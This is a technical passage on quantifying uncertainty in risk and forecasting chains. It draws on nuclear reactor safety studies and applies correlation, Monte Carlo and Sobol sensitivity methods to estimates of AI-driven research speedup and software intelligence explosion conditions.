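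No commercial reactor had yet suffered a core melt, so the study team couldn't count accidents. They traced each possible accident back to failures of individual parts. They multiplied the failure probabilities when an accident required several failures at once, and added them when any one failure was enough. Each probability had a lognormal range, and a Monte Carlo simulation combined the ranges. The median estimate was about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction.

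The NRC later asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the method but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. They couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, and they didn't offer a better range. They were sure only that a factor of 5 was too small. Lewis also distinguished between the estimate and its uncertainty on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. Science Applications, Inc. replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study was cautious, with a risk estimate most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that its range was too narrow, with error bars too small by a factor of 13.

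Lewis and colleagues found some poor lognormal fits, but doubted that any misstated a probability by more than a factor of two or three. They objected more to the thin data, to the way the team had applied detailed studies of two reactors to 98 others without widening the ranges, and to how it treated failures that happen together.

Their harshest criticism concerned three neighboring control rods, which help to shut down the nuclear reaction. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion tries. The study team also considered a model in which 1% of single-rod failures involve all the rods, which gives one in a million, and took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. The review says that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in two million.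 Even giving the joint-failure model only a 1% chance of being right would result in one in 100 million, ten times the study's figure.

Operating experience also suggested that the team had been too optimistic about shutdown systems. In 659 reactor-years, inspectors had found one system inoperable, during a test in Germany. From this, the review estimated that a shutdown system would fail about six times in 100,000 emergencies, four to five times the rate in WASH-1400.

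### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several parts at once. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems that were supposed to back one another up, partly because their cables ran too close together. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out.

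The WASH-1400 team treated the time of that last failure as random, and calculated a 63% chance that the four valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

The simplest way to include common causes is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each part's failures come from causes that disable all similar parts. If each of two pumps fails with probability $Q$, then

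$$P(\text{both fail}) = \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^2 + \beta Q.$$

Suppose each pump fails 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 10%. The chance that both fail by coincidence is 0.008%, and common causes add 0.1%, so the total is about one in 925, compared with one in 10,000 if the failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two pumps fail | All of three pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
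| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |

A third pump makes the system 100 times safer if the pumps fail independently, but only 8% safer if 10% of failures have a common cause.

### Two pumps with one unknown failure rate

In 1981, George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan explained why two pumps can be more likely to fail together than they seem, even if no fire or power cut ever affects both. Suppose the pumps are the same model, and its failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Either both pumps have the low rate or both have the high one, so the chance that both fail is the average of 0.1% squared and 1.9% squared, or about one in 5,500. Squaring the mean rate of 1% gives one in 10,000, which is too low.

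A simulation that drew each pump's rate separately would pair a good pump with a bad one half the time, although no such pair exists. It should draw the rate once per run and use it for both pumps. For a lognormal failure rate $\lambda$,

$$E[\lambda^2] = E[\lambda]^2\, e^{\sigma^2}.$$

With an error factor of 10, $\sigma$ is 1.4, and the mean of the squared rate is about seven times the square of the mean. For $n$ parts that must all fail, the correction is $e^{n(n-1)\sigma^2/2}$, which grows quickly:

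| Error factor of the shared failure rate | Correction for two parts | Correction for three parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 3 | 1.6x | 3.8x |
| 5 | 2.6x | 18x |
| 10 | 7.1x | 357x |

Moving the pumps to separate rooms protects against a fire but doesn't change this correction. Better data on the pump model would reduce it.

The NRC calls this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, current version 2017) covers how to handle the correlation in a PRA, a probabilistic risk assessment like WASH-1400. In the current version, the NRC warns that ignoring the correlation makes the estimates of both the mean risk and its uncertainty too low. Analysts must include the correlation or show that it is negligible. The least demanding category of analysis allows a point estimate of the risk, but only if the correlation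 is unimportant in the accidents that contribute most. Ignoring the correlation can also cause analysts to miss accidents entirely, because they discard combinations of failures that look too unlikely to matter.

*Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a companion guide from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, also recommends using one draw for all similar parts. In several plant models, the correlation added less than 10% to the total risk of core damage, partly because few of the main accidents depended on two similar parts failing together. The correlation matters much more for accidents that do, such as the simultaneous rupture of two valves. With an error factor of 3, ignoring the correlation changes the total risk by 10% when accidents involving such pairs make up about 18% of it. With an error factor of 10, the same change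 occurs when they make up only about 2%.

### Correlated factors in a product

For a speedup estimate, the useful measure of dependence is the correlation between the logarithms of two factors. It is 1 if the logarithms always move together in proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Each pair of factors adds a term to the variance:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

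Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between factors $i$ and $j$. If all $n$ factors have the same error factor and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the error factor of the product is

$$EF_{\text{total}} = EF^{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}}.$$

Consider again the five factors with medians of 1.5x and error factors of 2. Their product has a median of 7.6x at every correlation, but everything else changes:

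| Correlation between each pair | Error factor of the product | 90% range | Mean | Chance above 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 1.6x to 36x | 11.8x | 2% |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.9x to 61x | 16.9x | 7% |
| 0.5 | 14.7 | 0.5x to 111x | 28.8x | 12% |
| 1 | 32 | 0.2x to 243x | 69.9x | 19% |

At full correlation, the error factor is the same as if we had multiplied all the high ends. Multiplying the high ends is correct when the factors share one common error, though it is badly wrong when they are independent. Multiplying the means is safe for independent factors, but it gives 11.8x in every row, which is too low in all but the first.

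Weak correlations matter because there are many pairs of factors. Five factors form ten pairs, and ten form 45. With ten factors, a correlation of 0.2 between each pair raises the error factor of the product from 9 to 39. Splitting an estimate into finer steps therefore doesn't make it more precise if the steps share an error.

### Where speedup chains share errors

One survey often supplies several inputs. An analyst might ask staff how much AI raises their output per hour and how many useful hours it adds to their week, then multiply the answers. People who overstate AI's benefit in one answer will probably overstate it in the other. If overstatement gives each answer an error factor of 1.5, the product's error factor is 2.25 when the overstatements are identical, compared with 1.8 when they are independent.

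Averaging several estimates doesn't remove a shared error either. The geometric mean of 2.2x for labor uplift in spring 2026 had an error factor of about 1.6, assuming the three estimates behind it were independent. But all three concern Anthropic, and outsiders know its work mainly through what the company and its staff report. A shared error factor of 1.5 would raise the total error factor to about 1.9 and give a range of 1.2x to 4.1x. The widened range of 1.0x to 4.7x already covers that range.

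A benchmark, or standard test of AI models, can supply both the recent rate of progress and the baseline for comparison. Suppose the best models score 100, 115 and 145 on some index in three successive years. Progress has doubled from 15 points a year to 30. If the middle score is 3 points too high, the true rates are 12 and 33, and progress is 2.75 times as fast. If it is 3 points too low, the rates are 18 and 27, and progress is only 1.5 times as fast. An error in the middle score moves the two rates in opposite directions, while an error that stretches the whole scale by 20% leaves their ratio unchanged.

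The same growth rate can also appear in two ratios. In Anthropic's example of a ninefold year, training compute triples and software supplies the other factor of 3. If the ninefold total was measured correctly but training compute had actually grown 4.5x, software would have only doubled, and its share would be 0.32 instead of 0.50. A simulation that drew compute and software growth separately could include years in which both grew 4.5x, for a total of about 20x, even though we had measured a ninefold total.

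Finally, a company may buy more experiment compute because its staff have become more productive and can run more experiments. A high labor uplift then tends to come with a high compute ratio in Greenblatt's formula. If the labor uplift has a median of 4x and an error factor of 2, and the compute ratio has a median of 2x and an error factor of 1.5, software research goes 2.9x faster. That speedup has an error factor of 1.5 if the two inputs are independent and 1.7 if their correlation is 0.8.

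Deciding what to count as AI's effect matters more here than the wider range. If the company would not have bought the extra chips without AI, holding the compute ratio at 1 leaves out part of that effect.

### When errors cancel

In the ninefold year, any overestimate of compute growth produces an underestimate of software growth by the same factor. If each has a median of 3x and an error factor of 1.5, treating them as independent gives a total between 5.1x and 16x. But their correlation is −1, so the errors cancel and the total is always 9x. With a correlation of −0.5, the error factor of the product would be 1.5, compared with 1.8 for independent factors.

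The same negative correlation that narrows the range of the product makes the software share less certain. The share is the ratio of software growth to total growth, so higher software growth and lower compute growth both raise it. Its 90% range is 0.32 to 0.68, but a simulation with independent draws would give about 0.37 to 0.63.

It also arises when analysts choose inputs to fit a known result. If they know how fast software research has gone, a higher labor uplift implies a lower labor exponent. Let $a$ be the exponent and $L$ the logarithm of the uplift. If both follow bell curves and have covariance $C$, Bohrnstedt and Goldberger's result for the variance of a product is

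$$V(aL) = E(a)^2V(L) + E(L)^2V(a) + 2E(a)E(L)C + V(a)V(L) + C^2.$$

In the earlier example with a median uplift of 4x and an uncertain exponent averaging 0.55, the software research speedup had an error factor of 1.6. A correlation of −0.5 reduces it to 1.4, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1.8.

### Three ways to model dependence

If an analyst can name the common cause, the clearest method is to simulate it directly. In each run, the program draws one value for the survey's overstatement, uses it to correct every input from that survey, and then draws a separate error for each input. In the five-factor example, a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to giving all five factors one shared error and each factor its own separate error, all with an error factor of 1.63. The shared error accounts for 83% of the variance in the logarithm of the product, so research that narrowed it would help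 far more than research on any single factor.

Rank correlations are useful when the analyst suspects that two factors are connected but can't say exactly why. They measure how closely the order of one factor's draws matches the order of the other's. The program draws each factor from its own range, then rearranges the draws so that high values of one tend to be paired with high values of the other. Rearranging the draws doesn't change either factor's range.

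To choose the correlation, an analyst can imagine learning that one factor is at its 95th percentile and ask what percentile the other would probably be at. If the answer is still the 50th, the correlation is zero. An answer around the 79th corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

Some sets of correlations are impossible. Five factors can't all have correlations of −0.5 with one another, because if one is high and the other four are low, those four are moving together. The lowest correlation that all the pairs can share is −0.25. A correlation also doesn't determine how often extreme values coincide, which can greatly affect the top of the range.

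The third method bounds the mean of the product without assuming anything about how the factors depend on each other. For the five factors, the mean must be between 7.6x and 70x. The mean of the product's logarithm is the same under any dependence, so by Jensen's inequality the mean of the product is at least 7.6x. The mean is highest, at 70x, when all the factors rise and fall together.

Bounding the top of the range is harder. Each of the five factors has a 1% chance of exceeding its 99th percentile, which is 4.0x, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%. If none does, the product is at most 4.0^5, or about 1,020x. The product therefore exceeds 1,020x at most 5% of the time. This bound is loose, but the 243x from full correlation can be too low. Full correlation gives the highest possible mean, but other patterns of dependence can give a higher 95th percentile.

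Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to a point estimate when data were scarce, as long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. For the control rods, they dismissed the lower figure of one in a trillion as absurdly low. Bounds are easy to calculate for a series of yes-or-no steps. The chance that all of them happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. If six steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all six happen could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, while assuming independence gives 1.6%.

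### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an outcome look improbable by dividing it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities.

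The main mistake is to forget that each step's probability should assume that the earlier steps have already happened:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of surviving any one stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of surviving the second is 82%. For the third it is 89%, and after that it is close to 90%. The true chance of surviving all six is 27%. This is the same problem as with the two pumps, with the candidate's unknown strength in place of the unknown failure rate.

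Yudkowsky identifies two further mistakes. People are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, even when the earlier steps make it almost certain. They also tend to list only one route to an outcome that could happen in several ways.

However, critics can make this accusation against any low estimate with several steps. Multiplying probabilities is correct if they are properly conditional, and some outcomes do require a series of unlikely events. Judging the outcome as a whole has its own bias, since psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. Trump's victory also doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, although Silver later conceded that the figure had not come from a statistical model. A forecaster can guard against both biases by estimating the conditional steps, judging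 the whole outcome separately, and looking for the step that explains any large difference.

The same mistake can affect a chain of discounts. Rush's discounts for wordiness (1.5) and low-value code (about 2) reduced Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to a labor uplift of 1.6x. If the padding is already part of the low-value half, only the second discount applies, so the real increase is 4x and the labor uplift is 2x. Sampling the code can settle the question if the padding is removed before estimating how much of the remainder is low-value.

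## Running the simulation and finding the factor that matters

The formulas for combining error factors cover only simple products. Greenblatt's chain raises an uncertain uplift to an uncertain power and then averages the result with the contribution of training compute, so no simple formula gives the range of the answer. A Monte Carlo simulation can give that range in about ten lines of code.

### The procedure

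OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide for measurement laboratories from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, describes a procedure that works equally well for a speedup estimate:

1. Choose the number of draws, such as 100,000.
2. For each draw, pick a random value for every input from its distribution. Draw inputs that share an error together.
3. Put the values through the chain and record the overall progress speedup.
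4. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
5. Read off the percentiles. With 100,000 sorted results, the 5,000th is the 5th percentile, the 50,000th is the median and the 95,000th is the 95th percentile.
6. Count the results above the threshold. Their share of all the draws is the chance of exceeding it.
7. Repeat with fresh draws, and keep adding more until the answers stop changing.

The last step matters because random draws bring an error of their own. If the true share above the threshold is $p$, the share in $M$ draws has a standard error of

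$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}.$$

If the true share is 27%, the standard error of the simulated share is 4.4 percentage points with 100 draws and 0.4 points with 10,000. Making the answer ten times as accurate takes 100 times as many draws. OIML suggests running batches of at least 10,000 draws and stopping once the results are stable to the number of digits needed. The ends of the range usually need more draws to stabilize than the average.

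Even in 2008, a personal computer could run a million draws of a simple formula in a few seconds. But more draws reduce only the sampling error. They don't correct a badly chosen range.

### A case worked by hand

Suppose a company's labor uplift has a median of 4x and an error factor of 2. The labor exponent is 0.3, 0.55 or 0.7, the values Greenblatt considers plausible in the Redwood Research essay. We give them weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The software share is two thirds. The best guess for overall progress is then 1.76x, below Anthropic's 2x threshold. We want to estimate the probability that progress has nevertheless reached 2x.

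There are only three possible exponents, so we can answer this without a computer. Working backward through the chain as before, we find that overall progress doubles at a labor uplift of 21x, 5.3x or 3.7x, depending on the exponent.

Next we need the chance that the uplift exceeds each of those figures. An error factor of 2 means that the logarithm of the uplift has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.421. For an exponent of 0.55, the chance is

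$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(4/5.29)}{0.421}\right) = \Phi(-0.66) = 25\%.$$

The other two work the same way, and weighting the three chances gives the answer:

| Labor exponent | Weight | Labor uplift needed | Chance that the uplift is higher | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/4 | 21x | 0.004% | 0.0% |
| 0.55 | 1/2 | 5.3x | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 1/4 | 3.7x | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Total | | | | 27.0% |

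There is about a 27% chance that progress has doubled, even though the best guess is that it hasn't. A simulation would reach the same figure by drawing random values for the uncertain factors many times. One draw might pair an uplift of 5x with an exponent of 0.7, which gives 2.39x, and the next might pair 6x with 0.3, which gives 1.47x. The results would have a median of 1.69x, a mean of 1.78x and a 90% range of 1.2x to 2.7x.

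With the exponent fixed at 0.55, the chance is 25%. Uncertainty about the exponent raises that by less than two percentage points, because the low exponent lowers the chance nearly as much as the high one raises it. But learning the exponent could change the estimate a great deal, to practically zero if it is the low value or 57% if it is the high one.

The widened ranges for spring 2026 were centered on a labor uplift of 2.2x, an exponent of 0.5 and a software share of 0.55. Running the chain with these ranges gives a best guess of 1.27x and about a 3% chance that overall progress had doubled. Moving the center of the uplift range to October's 8x, which rests on informal reports, raises the best guess to 2.0x and the chance of a doubling to about 46%.

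### Tadepalli's two conditions

The same method can test whether the feedback loop between AI and AI research is strong enough to cause a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with compute and human staff held fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates whether recent trends are fast enough to produce one.

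Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Earlier models mostly treated research labor as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

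An explosion requires both parts to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, and research waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and there is no growth in the supply of AI labor. Meanwhile, new ideas get harder to find. The two conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1.$$

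The efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The capability returns, $r_C$, are the equivalent number for the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. If both exceed 1, each doubling of research effort yields more than enough progress to produce the next one.

Six inputs go into these formulas:

| Input | Baseline | Range | Shape | Median of the distribution |
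|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency ($g_\nu$) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Lognormal | 0.92 |
| Growth of research staff ($g_R$) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform | 0.86 |
| Growth of AI's time horizon ($g_h$) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Lognormal | 1.93 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software ($s$) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform | 0.51 |
| Tail index of task lengths ($k$) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform | 0.99 |
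| Elasticity of substitution between tasks ($\sigma$) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform | 0.42 |

The growth rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth, so 0.92 means efficiency grows 2.5x a year. The ranges are 95% intervals for the lognormal inputs and hard limits for the others.

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The tail index describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. At the baseline index of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

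To estimate efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. Half the weight goes to a rate of 1.17, implied by the price of running models that reach a given score on a science test. The other half is split evenly among estimates of 0.99 from language model training, 0.92 from image recognition and 0.09 from a study that retrained older models with and without individual innovations. That study found a far larger total gain, but most of it depended on model scale, and Tadepalli uses only the part that didn't.

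The last estimate is less than a tenth of the first and falls outside the simulated range of 0.42 to 2.02, but excluding it makes little difference to the efficiency condition. If each draw instead used one of the four estimates at random, with the same weights and each source's own error, efficiency growth would be fast enough in about 57% of draws, compared with Tadepalli's 56%.

### Why both conditions hold in only 49% of draws

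At the baselines, both conditions hold. The efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45, so someone who used only point estimates would conclude that recent trends are fast enough for an explosion. Tadepalli then took 200,000 draws of the six inputs:

| | At the baselines | Median of the draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
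| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold at the point estimates but in only 49% of draws, mostly because of uncertainty about efficiency. The point estimate for efficiency is only 7% above the threshold and could easily be off by a factor of two, so that condition holds only slightly more often than it fails. Even the choice of what to count as research effort can reverse the result. The upper end of the range for staff growth, 1.15, comes from also counting experiment compute as a research input. Using that value would lower the efficiency returns to 0.80, below the threshold.

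Requiring the second condition lowers the share of draws that qualify by another seven points. In 37% of draws capability is fast enough but efficiency isn't, in 7% it's the other way around, and in 7% both are too slow. If the two conditions were independent, both would hold in 56% × 85%, or 48%, of draws. The actual figure is slightly higher because staff growth is in the denominator of both ratios, so slow staff growth raises both returns.

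The capability baseline of 3.45 also makes the second condition look safer than it is, because some of its inputs are above their medians. Tadepalli's baseline uses 1.31 for the tail index, which has a median of 0.99, and 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution, which has a median of about 0.42. Putting all six medians into the formula gives capability returns of 1.93, close to the simulated median of 2.01 and far below the baseline. If the simulated returns had been centered on 3.45 with the same relative spread, the capability condition would have held in more than 97% of draws, and both conditions in about 55%.

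Both the point estimates and the ranges call for caution. Tadepalli estimated the baseline tail index from a set of 96 tasks that METR had timed people on, using only those longer than four hours. The low end of the range, 0.52, comes from the same set with a one-hour cutoff. There is no direct estimate of the elasticity between research tasks, so its baseline comes from a model of AI and the wider economy, and its lower limit of zero comes from Whitfill and Wu's work on compute bottlenecks. Someone who trusted the baselines more than the low ends could reasonably have chosen distributions that gave a higher share.

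Errors shared between inputs could also change the 49%, but not by much. Tadepalli draws the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data. But efficiency growth and the software share of horizon growth both depend on how fast algorithms improve, so both could be too low for the same reason. As long as one condition holds in 56% of draws and the other in 85%, both hold together in 41% to 56% of draws, however the inputs are related.

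The 49% is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Even if the model were exactly right, the data would be too noisy to give a precise probability, and the data describe past AI development rather than the present. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and AI with better research judgment than any human, which could help cause one. It doesn't cover a company that has completely automated its research either.

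The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and this comparison doesn't depend on where the threshold is or on staff growth, which cancels out. Other estimates of the returns to software research also fall on both sides of 1, with central values including 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 from Forethought's simulation and 1.89 from language models.

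### Sobol indices

A simulation can also show which input is responsible for most of the uncertainty. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish uncertainty analysis, which asks how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which asks which inputs make it uncertain. A common tool for sensitivity analysis is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. It is the share of the result's variance that we would expect to eliminate by learning one input exactly:

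$$S_i = 1 - \frac{E\left(\text{Var}[Y \mid x_i]\right)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

In a threshold question, $Y$ is 1 if a draw passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of passing. The variance is highest when $p$ is 50% and zero when the answer is certain.

In the case worked by hand, the chance of doubling was 27%, so the variance is 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.197. If we learned that the exponent was 0.3, the chance would be practically zero and so would the variance. At 0.55 the variance would be 0.189, and at 0.7 it would rise to 0.245, because a 57% chance is closer to even. The average of these three variances, weighted by probability, is 0.156, which is 21% below 0.197, so the exponent's index is 0.21. The same calculation for the labor uplift gives 0.46, so measuring staff productivity would help about twice as much as learning the exponent.

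The two first-order indices add up to 0.67. First-order indices never add up to more than 1, as *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) notes, and the remaining third here is interaction, the uncertainty that remains until we know both inputs. For example, an uplift of 4.5x doubles progress if the exponent is 0.7 but not if it is 0.55. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes the total index, which adds an input's interactions to its first-order index. The exponent's total index is 0.54, since learning the uplift alone would leave 54% of the variance.

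Tadepalli's indices for whether an explosion occurs are much more lopsided:

| Input | First-order Sobol index |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.11 |
| Tail index of task lengths | 0.02 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.02 |
| Software share of horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Growth of AI's time horizon | 0.00 |
| Everything except efficiency growth, together | 0.24 |

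Learning how fast efficiency is growing would eliminate 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would eliminate 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and those inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency in the most advanced models would do more than any other measurement to settle the question. Efficiency is also the suggested target for a government that wants to prevent an explosion. At the baseline, a cut of only about 6% would bring the efficiency returns down to 1. But that figure is another point estimate, and the cut would have to be 60% if the true returns were 2.52, the top of the 95% interval.

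An index depends partly on the ranges and formula used. A precise measurement of efficiency growth would lower its index and put another input first. The elasticity's index of 0.02 applies only to Tadepalli's model, in which automating more tasks gradually loosens the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the elasticity between compute and labor is decisive. If it is below 1, an explosion can happen only if discoveries build on one another so strongly that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without AI.

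### Varying one input at a time

A more common kind of sensitivity analysis moves one input at a time to the ends of its range while holding the others at their best guesses. Analysts often show the results in a tornado plot, a bar chart with one bar for each input. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42% of the sensitivity analyses they could classify used this method. The method is reliable only for linear models, in which changing an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one case in ten.

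In the case worked by hand, raising the labor uplift from 2x to 8x increases overall progress from 1.3x to 2.4x, and raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 increases progress from 1.3x to 2.1x. An analyst who changed only one factor at a time would not see that the two high values together give 3.2x, or that with an exponent of 0.3 even an uplift of 8x gives only 1.6x.

Tadepalli's capability condition shows how badly varying one input at a time can mislead. Capability returns start at 3.45. They fall to 1.37 if the tail index is at the bottom of its range, and to 1.35 if the elasticity is zero. The worst values of the other inputs reduce them by less. No single change makes the condition fail, so someone using this method would conclude that capability is always fast enough. But when the tail index and the elasticity are both at their lowest, the returns are 0.53. Across the random draws,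 the condition fails 15% of the time.

The method misses such combinations because it tests only points near the best guess. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* shows this geometrically. If each input's range is one side of a cube, moving one input at a time from the center reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. Every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. With three inputs, that sphere fills about half of the cube. With Tadepalli's six it would fill 8%, and with ten, 0.25%.

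One-at-a-time analysis remains popular because it is easy to interpret. When only one input changes, any change in the result must come from that input. Saltelli and colleagues also suspect that analysts favor it because varying everything at once may produce a range so wide that the client doesn't want to see it. A range that wide can also tempt an analyst to narrow the inputs until the result looks useful. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges. For a speedup estimate close to a safety threshold, a reviewer should ask for the ranges and the reasons behind them before looking at the resulting probability.

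## When extreme draws decide the answer

A simulation's average can depend on a small share of its draws. In the five-factor example, setting every factor to the top of its range raises the product by 235 from its median of 7.6x, while setting them all to the bottom lowers it by only 7. With enough spread, this asymmetry produces a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average.

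### Where the mean falls

The mean of a lognormal distribution is at the percentile $\Phi(\sigma/2)$, so it climbs as the distribution widens. The top draws also contribute more of it:

| Five-factor product | Independent factors | Fully correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.6x | 7.6x |
| Mean | 11.8x | 69.9x |
| Percentile of the mean | 68th | 85th |
| Share of the mean from the top 5% of draws | 24% | 68% |
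| Share of the mean from the top 1% of draws | 8% | 41% |

Someone told only that the average was 70x would probably not guess that 85% of the draws were lower. The median better summarizes what to expect, and it hardly depends on how far the tail extends.

The mean is the right figure when the consequences grow in proportion to the quantity. If being unprepared cost a company $1 million for each multiple of speedup, its expected loss would depend on the mean, and the rare draws with speedups in the hundreds would belong in the calculation. But an analyst who reports such a mean should also report how much of it comes from the top 1% of draws, since those draws usually have the least evidence behind them. A fat tail also makes the mean harder to estimate accurately. The fully correlated product needs about 60 times as many draws as the independent one for the same relative accuracy.

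For a rule such as Anthropic's doubling threshold, the most useful figure is the chance of exceeding it. Every draw above 2x counts equally toward that chance, so the chance is the same whether the highest draw is 200x or 2,000,000x.

### When each speedup raises the next

The chains so far convert a given labor uplift into a rate of progress. In a software intelligence explosion, faster progress would also raise the uplift, and an error in one input would compound at every step.

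Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers, so each doubling of software doubles the research workforce. If the returns to software research are $r$, so that doubling cumulative effort doubles software $r$ times, one doubling of software requires that effort to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, and each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so

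$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and the doublings speed up. When the first takes time $T$, the whole endless series adds up to

$$\frac{T}{1 - 2^{1/r-1}}.$$

| Returns to software research ($r$) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000x) | Time for 40 doublings (about a trillion x) | Time for endless doublings |
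|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2.5T | 2.5T | 2.5T |
| 1.2 | 6.3T | 9.1T | 9.2T |
| 1.05 | 8.7T | 23T | 31T |
| 1 | 10T | 40T | Never finishes |
| 0.95 | 12T | 89T | Never finishes |
| 0.8 | 25T | 5,400T | Never finishes |

Lowering $r$ by about 10%, from 1.05 to 0.95, turns a runaway process into one that keeps slowing down. An error of that size could easily move Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 across the threshold between the two. Over the first ten doublings, though, 0.95 and 1.05 give fairly similar results, so the threshold matters most if software has a great deal of room to improve.

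These times assume that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research per week. Forethought thinks duplicated work and limited compute would make the gain much smaller, and its central estimate is 1.23x. With that estimate, the ratio becomes $2^{0.3(1/r-1)}$, and the endless series takes 7T when $r$ is 3.6, 29T when $r$ is 1.2 and about 100T when $r$ is 1.05. The threshold for acceleration is still an $r$ of 1.

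### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

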